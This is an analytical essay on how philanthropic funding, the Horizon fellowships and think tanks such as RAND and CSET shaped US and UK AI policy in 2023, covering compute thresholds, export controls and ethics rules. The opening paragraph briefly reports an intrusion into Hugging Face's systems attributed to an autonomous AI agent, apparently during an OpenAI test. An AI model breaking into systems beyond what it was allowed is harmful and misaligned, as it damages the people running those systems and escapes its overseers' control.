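A shock could also come without anyone recognising it as an AI problem. A hospital blackout caused by an AI-assisted attack looks like any other blackout, and investigators might need months to discover the model's part in it. By then legislators would have passed a law on hospital security and moved on. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems, by contrast, it attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent, though it didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI came forward the following week. But OpenAI was investigating its own test and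 chose to publish, which a criminal using a stolen model would not do.

Leicht's most distinctive argument is that the first AI shock will matter most, and that it could draw the wrong kind of attention. Suppose the first big scandal is a faked video that causes a stock market panic. Congress would turn to experts on media and elections, pass a law on deepfakes, and form its opinions about AI along the way. When a more dangerous failure came later, the parties would already have taken sides.

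This differs from the idea of a single policy window, because other windows may open but advocates would find them harder to use. Baumgartner and Jones's theory suggests more room to revise policy later, and Congress did revisit the PATRIOT Act, but that took 14 years. If transformative AI arrives in ten years, a revision that slow would come after it.

Leicht still supports preparation. He wants more capacity to quickly identify AI's role in an attack, and alliances with unions and other groups whose issues might come up first. He also wants advocates to stop defending politically hopeless proposals by saying that a disaster will make them popular. Relying on a future shock is risky for anyone, because the current window might be the best they get.

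Some campaigns go further and say that waiting for a warning shot distracts from the steady work of persuasion. People who have never heard the case for AI regulation may not see an accident as evidence for it. Those who expect sudden openings can accept this and still keep some proposals in reserve, avoid using up their credibility on demands that can't succeed yet, and get to know officials before asking them for anything. The practical disagreement is about how to divide effort between current campaigns and preparation. A campaign that puts everything into this year's bill has nothing ready if a crisis comes next year, but one that only prepares may miss a chance to pass something now.

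### Plans that nobody used

Like stories about successful policy entrepreneurs, the precedents leave out people who prepared proposals but never got a policy window. They also leave out plans that governments ignored when a crisis came, because advocates start with a crisis that led to a well-known law and look back for an earlier proposal.

Studying only the drafts that became law can make drafting look more effective than it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that advocates prepare 100 drafts, a relevant crisis comes for 30 of them, and legislators adopt five. Someone who studies the five laws will find an earlier draft behind each one and may conclude that drafting works. But a funder who pays for a draft has a 5% chance of seeing it adopted, or about 17% if a relevant crisis comes.

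Even the five successes might owe little to the drafts. Washington produces so many proposals that a law on almost any subject will resemble an earlier proposal. To find out whether drafting helps, researchers would have to compare crises that had a good draft ready with similar crises that had none, and see how often each kind led to a law and whether the law was good.

The histories mention some of the missing cases. Swagel recounts that from the summer of 2006, Treasury staff worked on broad responses to a wide range of shocks. Two of those shocks, the failure of a major financial institution and huge losses at hedge funds, occurred in the financial crisis. The staff had also considered terrorist attacks, natural disasters, blackouts and a large default by a national government, but a list of laws that followed crises would leave out that work. Wilkinson and colleagues, who deserve credit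 for including a failure among their three cases, note that governments departed from established public health practice in the pandemic. Having a plan therefore did not guarantee that governments would follow it.

Estimates of what preparation costs have the same problem. Carnegie and MacArthur made many grants on nuclear security in the 1980s and early 1990s, and Soskis left the total they spent as a question for further research. The stakes were so high that Nunn-Lugar could have justified the whole amount several times over. But a funder who pays only for the last step, one study and one briefing, is buying much less than those foundations did.

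Funders could get better evidence by listing AI proposals before the next crisis. They could record which proposals exist as full drafts, which exist only as ideas, and which officials have read them, then check what legislators use after the crisis. The comparison would be imperfect, because people tend to draft the ideas they think most likely to pass, but it would at least count the drafts that went unused.

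## Placement records of government fellowships

Ashton Carter was able to help draft the Nunn-Lugar bill on the day he briefed the senators partly because they already knew him. Fellowships are meant to help specialists form such connections by paying them to work in a government office or think tank. They also leave better records than most AI governance work, since it is fairly easy to count how many fellows found a host and how many stayed in policy.

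In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications for a Technology Policy Fellowship in Washington, covering AI and biotechnology. It wanted to help people who shared its interests gain policy experience and find out whether the work suited them. The first class started in 2022, and a new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, then took over the programme.

### From application to office

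Horizon's call for its 2027 class, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, sets out this timetable:

1. Candidates apply by 30 August 2026. They answer written questions, give interviews and do a short paid work test, and Horizon checks their references. It makes most offers by the end of November.
2. From January to March, the new fellows train remotely and part-time. They learn how the federal government works and how to write policy memos, and they meet in Washington for a weekend.
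3. In April and May, fellows approach the offices they want to join. Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews, but each office decides whom to accept. Under the 2021 rules, anyone in the think tank or agency tracks who found no host within two months had to leave the programme.
4. Fellows usually start work in the summer. Horizon pays them and the host directs their work. Junior fellows, who can only go to think tanks, serve six months and the others a year, with the possibility of a second term.

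Fellows therefore wait most of a year between applying and starting a placement, and a policy window can open and close in that time. Horizon also runs an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people with policy experience in executive branch offices as soon as possible.

### Rules on staff paid by outsiders

In 1977 the House of Representatives banned private support for its members' official work, and its ethics committee applies the ban to free labour as well as money. The committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) exempts fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and don't give special interests an undue advantage. An office may choose its fellow but may not raise money for the programme. It also should not give the fellow duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor. In one of the manual's examples, a scientist paid by a drug company may work for the Science Committee,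 but not on legislation that would directly benefit the company. According to the manual, House rules are technically unenforceable against people who aren't House employees.

The Senate has a stricter rule about funding. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars fellows funded mainly by one company, individual or industry from working on issues related to that funder's interests. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, Senate supervisors must also report who pays a fellow and how much, while the House has no such requirement. POGO reviewed 630 ethics and disclosure forms from Senate fellows, most of them from 2016 to 2018, and still found potential conflicts of interest.

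The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a nonprofit lend people to an executive-branch agency while paying their salaries. Federal conflict-of-interest law then applies to them, so they may not handle matters that affect their employer's finances.

All these rules are easier to apply to a company than to a foundation. A drug company makes money from a favourable bill, but a foundation that wants stricter AI laws may gain nothing financially from them. If wanting a policy counts as an "interest", a Senate fellow funded mainly by one donor worried about AI could hardly work on AI. If it doesn't, the donor can pay for staff who deal with the issue the donor hopes to influence.

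### Horizon's growth

Open Philanthropy listed 15 fellows in the first class, ten working on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. Only three of the AI fellows worked inside government: one at the federal cybersecurity agency, one with Senator Martin Heinrich and one with a Senate Commerce subcommittee. Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for the class, or just under $200,000 per fellow.

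Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, had helped launch CSET. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that CSET found it easier to hire policy people and teach them about AI than to take a chance on technical people with no policy experience. He wanted a programme that would give technical people a way into policy work. Open Philanthropy agreed to host a trial, which he ran independently.

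Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* draws on tax filings to list $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures. Nearly 60% of the total came through donor-advised funds, which let people give without appearing in the recipient's public records, so outsiders can't tell who originally gave most of the money. Grantable reports that Horizon spent $5.2 million in 2024 and ended the year with $20 million in assets, enough for nearly four years at that rate.

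The calls for applicants show rising pay and a growing network:

| | Base pay, fellows | Base pay, junior fellows | Fellows and alumni | Matched with a host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | $105,000 | $70,000 | not given | not given |
| 2026 class | $113,000 | $75,000 | more than 85 | 100% |
| 2027 class | $130,000 | $78,000 | more than 100 | nearly 100% |

The 2027 class also has a new senior level that pays at least $190,000, for people with about 12 or more years' experience. In 2023, Zwetsloot warned against paying so much that the programme attracted people who wouldn't later accept a government salary.

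Past hosts of Horizon fellows include the departments of State and Commerce, the defence research agency DARPA, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Carnegie Endowment. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. That figure includes jobs at think tanks, so it doesn't show how many stayed in government.

### The 2023 investigation

By October 2023, Horizon fellows were working for several of the senators who mattered most for AI legislation. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation, reported that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer relied on Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI bills, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow. Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.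 Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

Bordelon alleged that the fellows were already involved in negotiations over AI regulation and had close ties to a network pushing Washington to focus on long-term dangers. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also thought licensing would entrench the largest AI companies. Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at POGO, argued that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He saw a conflict in Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, though he pledged to put any returns into philanthropy.

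Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made a related criticism. He described a sense that Congress would take up AI once and then stop paying attention. This is also a short-window argument, used here against the funders. Time spent on long-term risk may well displace work on present harms if Congress deals with AI only once, but there is more room for both if it returns to the subject every few years.

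Zwetsloot replied that Horizon had no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it was responsible for the programme. But a programme document from August 2022 invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", and added that the programme valued ideological diversity. The programme thus selected people partly for their interests, which probably affects the opinions a class will hold, though it isn't the same as selecting people for their opinions.

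Heinrich's office said he decided his own policy and that senior aides supervised the fellow. Young's office said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do with AI policy. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow, whom it had since hired, had worked largely on a law about computer chips and science funding. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan, and Rounds's office didn't respond.

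The investigation shows that fellows had access to important offices. For instance, photographs show at least two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI. But the investigation doesn't identify any clause that a fellow wrote or decision that a fellow changed. Fortune (2023) went further and described Open Philanthropy's influence as covert, although Horizon's website named the fellows and their hosts. The first class was also more varied than the criticism implies. One fellow worked on equity in government technology, and another had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives, one of the groups that held a rival briefing for Congress on AI and civil rights.

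In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* made a similar complaint about a different policy. It counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that some had worked on limiting chip exports to China. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill on the subject that August. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with it. A source close to Horizon said fellows disagreed with one another about export controls.

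### Older fellowships

Congress was using fellows paid by outsiders long before Horizon existed. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has been placing scientists in government for about 50 years. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reports that it placed more than 270 in 2023. TechCongress had sent nearly 100 technologists to Congress since 2016, compared with the 15 Horizon fellows that the *Examiner* counted there. TechCongress splits its fellows equally between the parties. Its founder, a former congressional aide, is wary of applicants who want to work only on AI, whereas Horizon recruits people for their knowledge of particular technologies.

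TechCongress's founder said in 2023 that two-thirds of its fellows want to stay in Congress but just under a third can, because offices lack the money to hire them. Horizon's 90% can't be compared with these figures, because a TechCongress fellow who wanted a Senate job but settled for a think tank would count as a success by Horizon's measure.

AAAS also showed how quickly an established programme can respond to a policy window. In July 2023 Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who also advised OpenAI, told AAAS's chief executive that the next annual class would arrive too late to help Congress with AI. By October, AAAS had six AI fellows in Senate offices. About 35% of the money came from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and IBM, but AAAS said these companies had no influence over who was chosen or where they went. Horizon contributed $150,000. The political deadline favoured fast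 placement in this case, although nothing suggests that the money would otherwise have gone to research. AAAS could probably move so fast only because it had decades of practice and contacts.

Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, objects that fellows typically leave within a year or two, so lawmakers never build up lasting expertise. Congress had its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in 1995. The office cost $22 million a year at the end. An equivalent today would cost nearly $100 million, according to one estimate in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, or about 19 times what Horizon spent in 2024.

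Zwetsloot agrees that fellowships alone aren't a long-term solution. In *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is…*, Irwin (2026) reported in October, more than four years after the first class began, that still no House member appeared to directly employ anyone to work only on AI. Representative Nate Moran was about to hire the first such staffer. Committees employ some AI specialists, but the majority party hires most committee staff, so these specialists can lose their jobs when control of the House changes.

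### Would the fellows have gone into policy anyway?

Horizon's retention figures don't show how many alumni owe their careers to the fellowship, because applicants already want to work in government and some would have found another way in. Founders Pledge's charity evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, relied on interviews with fellows and others in policy. All the fellows interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. But the evaluation had no comparison group, and Founders Pledge judged that it was too early to be confident about the effect on careers.

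*Getting your foot in the door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) followed 2,141 fellows and finalists from four other programmes for up to 19 years. The finalists, who had reached the last stage of selection but never became fellows, served as a comparison group. The study compared how each group's employment changed after applying, which removes fixed differences between them. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap then shrank but was still significant eight years after the programme began.

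This is good evidence that fellowships can change careers. The 30 points are less certain to apply to Horizon, because the four programmes cover areas such as child welfare and state government. The method also can't rule out that the selectors picked the finalists whose interest in government was about to grow.

Linos and colleagues also found that 57% of the unsuccessful finalists worked in government at some point. If 57% of Horizon's unsuccessful finalists also went into policy careers, its 90% figure would mean that the fellowship added about 33 policy careers for every 100 fellows. This estimate is rough because the two percentages measure different things. Horizon could improve it by tracking its own finalists in the same way.

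Even then, it would be unclear what policy would have been without the fellows. If a fellow drafts a clause on testing AI models, the fellowship made a difference only if nobody else in the office would have written something similar. Open Philanthropy noted in 2021 that 100 offices had been interested in 30 AAAS congressional fellows two years earlier, so in many offices the alternative to a fellow may have been no specialist at all. But by October 2023 Heinrich and Rounds each had an AAAS fellow working on AI as well as one from Horizon. Replacements were easiest to find in the offices with the most influence over AI bills, so fellows placed there may have made the least difference.

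### The staff cuts of 2025

The Trump administration froze federal hiring in January 2025 and soon began dismissing thousands of recently hired employees. An agency pays no salary for a fellow on Horizon's payroll, so it saves little by dismissing one. Fellows were at greater risk when the fellowship ended and they needed a job offer from the agency to stay, and in the first year or two of that job, when new employees are easiest to dismiss.

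Horizon's figures show little sign of damage from the cuts. Its summer 2025 call for applications still gave a placement rate of 100% (Opportunity Desk, 2025). A year later the rate was "nearly" 100%, and the share of alumni in policy and government jobs was over 90% in both years. Founders Pledge had earlier reported that every fellow who finished stayed in policy or public service. The cuts might explain the decline, but so might the larger number of alumni.

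Many alumni could also have left government without lowering these totals. An alumnus who lost an agency job in February and joined a think tank in May would still count towards the 90%. Horizon would have to publish how many alumni held federal jobs at the start and end of 2025 for anyone to measure the effect of the cuts.

In February 2025 President Trump ordered an end to the government's own Presidential Management Fellows Program, one of the four fellowships that Linos and colleagues had studied. Horizon's private funding protected it from a similar order, and by 2026 it was recruiting experienced people for executive branch offices under the same administration.

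## Tracing funded people and ideas into the policies of 2023

In 2023 the American and British governments adopted AI policies that resembled proposals from people whose work Open Philanthropy had funded. The resemblance by itself is weak evidence that the funding influenced those policies, because companies, academics and civil servants were proposing similar things that year. Horizon's records show where its fellows went, but not whether any policy would have been different without them.

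### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for intermediate steps that the claim implies and its rivals don't. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two of the tests it uses. A claim has to pass a "hoop test" to stay credible, but passing doesn't prove it. "Smoking gun" evidence nearly proves a claim, but a true claim can easily lack it.

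If researchers at RAND shaped a rule in President Biden's executive order on AI, their ideas must have reached the White House before he signed it. This is a hoop test, and passing it is weak evidence because many other people's ideas reached the White House too. A dated RAND draft containing the rule's wording would be a smoking gun. If nobody finds one, the claim may still be true, because governments rarely publish such drafts.

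Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose someone starts out thinking the claim is as likely to be true as false:

- True claims pass the hoop test 95% of the time and false ones 60% of the time. Passing raises the claim's probability from 50% to 61%, and failing cuts it to 11%.
- The smoking gun turns up 30% of the time if the claim is true and 2% of the time if it is false. Finding it raises the probability to 94%, and not finding it only lowers it to 42%.

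Even conclusive evidence that a rule came from a funded person or idea leaves open the possibility that officials would have written much the same rule anyway. A funder who wants to know what a grant achieved has to consider that possibility separately.

### What the executive order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of powerful general-purpose models report to the government their training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful (Federal Register, 2023). Under the same law, owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies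 to report foreign customers who trained certain large models.

Until the department set its own thresholds, the reporting rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (an operation is roughly one addition or multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The rule also covered computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second, which is fast enough to reach 10^26 in about 12 days.

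The reporting rule didn't require anyone to get a licence, and it didn't let the government stop a release. The order separately required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for red-team testing within 270 days.

### The 10^26 threshold

A compute threshold is a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, calls the order the first working example. It also says regulators might like the idea because developers can estimate computing power before training starts, regulators can check it afterwards, and a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies. These advantages suggest officials might have arrived at the idea on their own.

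But people close to Open Philanthropy were developing it before the order. In March 2023 Jason Matheny, who had led CSET and now ran RAND, told a Senate committee that the government should consider tracking where high-performance AI hardware went and what people used it for. In his testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), he also suggested considering a regulatory framework, but gave no threshold. Muehlhauser's list of twelve ideas, published the next month, included chip tracking and licences for large clusters and frontier models.

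In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed requiring developers of the most capable models to register and report to regulators. The paper also proposed risk assessments before release, checks by outside experts, and either penalties or licences to enforce safety standards. An appendix gave 10^26 operations as an example of where a legal definition might start.

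Markus Anderljung, the lead author, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Open Philanthropy had funded both by 2020. The acknowledgements list Muehlhauser and Karnofsky among the people who gave comments or ideas, so Open Philanthropy staff knew about the work before it came out, but what they suggested is unknown.

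The paper was also partly the work of the AI industry. Eight of its 24 authors listed affiliations with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere, compared with five from GovAI and the Center for a New American Security. Everyone who contributed substantive ideas or work is listed as an author, and the paper includes a caveat that they don't all endorse every claim. Sara Hooker of Cohere, one of the 24, wrote a year later that compute thresholds, as governments were using them, were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* It would therefore be wrong to treat the paper as bought by philanthropy, although philanthropy had helped build the organisation where its lead author worked.

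The claim that this research shaped the threshold passes its hoop tests. The idea was public almost four months before the order, and officials working on AI could hardly have missed a paper with authors from so many leading companies. The matching number is weaker evidence than a smoking gun, because anyone who wanted a round number somewhat above existing models might have chosen 10^26, which was several times more compute than any developer had used.

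Others did choose differently. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), published in the same month as the order, suggested starting at the level of existing models such as GPT-4. The European Union settled on 10^25 for its AI Act. If officials working alone would have been equally likely to pick 10^25, 10^26 or 10^27, they would have matched the paper's 10^26 by luck one time in three. The match would then at most triple the odds that they borrowed the number, raising an even chance to 75%, which is decent evidence but well short of proof.

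The order's less obvious numbers would be better evidence of influence. If a draft from before October contained the limit for biological models, or the rule that a cluster's machines must be connected at more than 100 gigabits a second, there would be little doubt that officials got it from that draft.

Critics attacked the threshold itself. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model that large. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face thought the measure was a good-faith proposal but was already becoming obsolete in 2024 because developers were getting more out of smaller models. Even so, the idea spread. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says 10^26 has become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny.

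The threshold went from an example in an appendix to a presidential order in under four months. The policy stream evidently produced something usable after attention had arrived, which Kingdon's followers would not expect. But the result was a reporting rule rather than a regulator, and the people who produced it had been working on AI policy for years.

### RAND's part in the order

The most direct link between funded people and the text of the order is RAND. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, had worked at the White House during Biden's presidency and before that at IARPA, the intelligence research agency that Matheny once led. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that in April 2023 he emailed his plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and wrote that about 40 congressional staff from both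 parties had already received it. He told the recipients that it wasn't a RAND report and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan wasn't final.

In September, Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee six proposals in his testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023). The table compares his testimony with the executive order that Biden signed six weeks later.

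| Alstott's proposals | The order |
|---|---|
| Owners report clusters of more than about 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and check who runs very large computations on them | Owners report large clusters, and cloud companies report some foreign customers |
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations must keep them secure | Developers of models above 10^26 operations report how they keep them secure |
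| Independent assessors test frontier models, and the government could hold back unsafe ones | Developers report test results, with no power to hold a model back |
| A safe harbour lets companies share safety problems | Not among the reporting rules |
| Sellers of synthetic genetic material check their customers and screen orders (two proposals) | A screening framework, backed by conditions on federal research money |

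The order and Alstott's plan overlap a good deal. But the order mostly asks for information, whereas Alstott wanted to impose duties, and it includes no power to block dangerous models, which was the most important part of his plan. The details differ too. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them would have fallen well below the order's limit for clusters.

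The missing powers don't show that RAND had little influence. A president can't create a licensing system by executive order alone, but the Defense Production Act already let him demand information. Officials who agreed with everything Alstott wanted might still have had to settle for requiring reports.

In December 2023 Politico published a second investigation, this one into RAND's role in the order. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised it in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to his summary, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting and testing rules. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the order days before Biden signed it. A RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations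 for some provisions.

Both sides therefore agree that RAND contributed, which is about as well established as it could be without the documents. They disagree about how much it contributed. "Initial recommendations" and "substantial written drafts" could even describe the same papers, depending on how closely officials followed them. Comparing RAND's papers with the final text would settle the question.

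Cruz went further and claimed that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. The table supports this only if addressing a subject counts as adopting Alstott's proposal on it. In his openly hostile letter, Cruz portrays the order as an attempt to control speech and asks RAND about its earlier research on misinformation. The letter is a useful summary of what each side had said, but its conclusions need checking.

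The role of Open Philanthropy's money is harder to establish than the role of RAND itself. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes a gift of $5.5 million for Matheny to spend as he chose, which he put into a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy then gave another $10.5 million on the same terms, which also supported RAND's graduate school and a centre for research on China. Neither grant description mentions an executive order.

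The first gift came in April 2023, when Alstott was already emailing a detailed plan that dozens of congressional staff had seen, so it is very unlikely to have paid for the thinking behind that plan. It might have paid for later work, including work on the order, but RAND said that the money had no bearing on its recommendations and that strict rules stop funders from influencing its analysis. The funder may have given money to people who already agreed with it, in which case the grants let them do more without changing their views.

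### Red-team testing and the safety institute

The case for crediting philanthropy with the order's testing provisions is weaker. In 2020 Congress told NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks, and civil servants began that work well before ChatGPT appeared. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP's AI Bill of Rights* reported in January 2023 that NIST was about to release the final version. The order then asked NIST to write a companion to that framework for generative AI.

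In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also made voluntary commitments to the White House that covered internal and external testing before release. Anderljung and colleagues had recommended something similar that month, but the companies were already negotiating with the White House. Without the paper, the order would very probably still have mentioned red-team testing. Funded researchers may have added the duty to hand over the results, which turned a promise into a legal requirement.

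NIST announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after the order, whose testing and reporting rules don't mention an institute. *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024) shows members of both parties asking for money to establish it in February 2024. An institute was a natural place for the testing work the order gave NIST, and Britain was setting one up at the same time. Nothing comparable to RAND's acknowledged help connects a funded group to the decision to create the institute, so the case for philanthropic influence on it is weak.

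### From CSET to the White House

Matheny's career is the clearest example of a funded expert entering government. He moved from CSET to the White House in March 2021 and led its policy on technology and national security. According to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) that Congress holds, he became RAND's president in July 2022.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses government records to show that Matheny also hired his colleague Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. Buchanan later became Biden's special adviser on AI. Georgetown University kept paying his salary, as the law on lending staff to government allows.

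The same records show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month. Without those reimbursements, this arrangement could suggest that Open Philanthropy was paying a White House official, since it provided nearly all of CSET's money. Buchanan said he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

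Open Philanthropy had hoped for moves like these. Its 2019 explanation of the founding grant lists preparing CSET's staff and students "for key roles within the policy community" among the centre's goals. This statement, made two years before the appointments, is very good evidence of intention, but it doesn't establish that the grant caused them.

Matheny would have been a strong candidate even without the grant, given the government experience for which Open Philanthropy had backed him. Buchanan had already published a book on cybersecurity and taught at Georgetown, but his appointment is more likely to have depended on CSET, because Matheny, who hired him, had been his boss there. The grant may have mattered more because it put the two men in the same small organisation before Matheny gained the power to hire than because it made either of them employable.

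Other donors had similar connections. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an article from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, discusses reports that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid several people in the White House science office, including its chief of staff. Anyone who attributes the administration's AI policy to Open Philanthropy's network has to explain why Schmidt's didn't have just as much effect.

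### The chip controls of October 2022

The October 2022 export controls are a better test of early funding's effect on policy than the executive order is. They limited China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. They came seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the surge of public interest in AI that followed can't explain them.

None of the 37 governance grants that Open Philanthropy listed up to 2020 has chips or export controls in its title, so any contribution probably came through broader support for think tanks. CSET's researchers had been studying China's dependence on foreign chips and chip-making equipment since 2019. Their work gave officials details they would not have had from a general wish to slow China down, such as which machines were hardest to replace.

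Buchanan is the best link between CSET and the chip export controls. The *Examiner* cites a description of him as "one of the key architects" of the administration's attempt to restrict chip exports. Matheny could have helped with the early work, but he left the White House about four months before the controls came out. Buchanan's role and CSET's research together make it fairly likely that the centre contributed something.

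But there are strong rival explanations. The first Trump administration had cut off the Chinese company Huawei from much American chip technology and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China its most advanced chip-making machines. Career officials therefore had the motive and some practice before CSET had published much. The national commission on AI also recommended tighter controls on equipment in 2021. Matheny was a member, so its influence can't be fully separated from his, but Congress created the commission and Schmidt chaired it.

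Competition with China seems to have made some further controls likely whatever CSET did, but CSET's people and research may have affected how well officials targeted them. If so, slow research on supply chains was useful because someone who knew it later held a job where they could use it, which makes it hard to treat placement and research as strict alternatives.

### Britain's taskforce, summit and institute

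British policy changed direction during 2023. In April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the COVID-19 vaccine taskforce. The original aim was largely industrial, to build British capability in AI and help the country adopt it safely. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, and the investor Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair. The government soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and it concentrated on testing for dangerous abilities. The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November, when the summit took place at Bletchley Park.

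One funded organisation plausibly influenced the change. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022, organised a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and the heads of the main AI companies signed it. The statement came out on 30 May. Sunak responded publicly within days and announced the summit about a week after its release.

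However, the order of events counts against giving the statement much credit for the summit. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and the government's account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats. He also wanted Britain to lead in AI, and a summit offered him an international role as an election approached. The companies' access to Sunak and his own interest would be enough to explain the summit, though the statement probably made it easier to justify.

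Influence is easier to see in the staffing. Hogarth had published an essay in April calling for a slower race towards what he called "God-like AI", so ministers knew his views when they made him chair. His money came from technology, not a fellowship. Jade Leung, who joined the taskforce that autumn, had worked at GovAI before OpenAI and was a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. The taskforce also named the Center for AI Safety among its first partners. Public money paid for the taskforce and the institute, but philanthropy had supported some of the organisations where their experts gained experience.

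Politico claimed in an October 2023 investigation that researchers linked to effective altruism "now largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members worry about extinction. The sentence includes no names or examples. The claim is exaggerated if it refers to all British AI policy, because the government still left most of that to existing regulators. It is closer to the truth for the taskforce, a small body that had to recruit people who could test frontier models within months, when many such people worked for companies or philanthropically funded groups.

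### Undue influence or scarce expertise

Critics of this network came from different parts of politics. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian thought Open Philanthropy was copying Schmidt by "planting various people in various places". David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of Congress's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the Horizon fellows in Congress came from. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby using an arm's-length foundation to pay for foreign policy experts on Capitol Hill. Cruz believed the network was helping large AI companies shut out competitors.

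These complaints describe two motives. One is ideological. The funders believed AI might cause a catastrophe and wanted governments to believe it too. The other is financial. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, Muehlhauser sat on its board, and Karnofsky was married to its president. In September 2023, the month before the order, Matheny became one of the five trustees of a body that oversees Anthropic.

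The ideological motive is well documented, since Open Philanthropy had published its worries about AI for years. There is less evidence for a financial motive. CSET's founding grant came two years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, so that investment can't explain the early grants. The companies also disagreed about policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported licences for advanced AI, which Alstott and Matheny were recommending, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them in June 2023 because they looked like "picking winners". It would have been strange for a network working for Anthropic to promote a policy that one of the company's founders publicly rejected. The conflict of interest still remains, and RAND's reply that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee" deals only with money.

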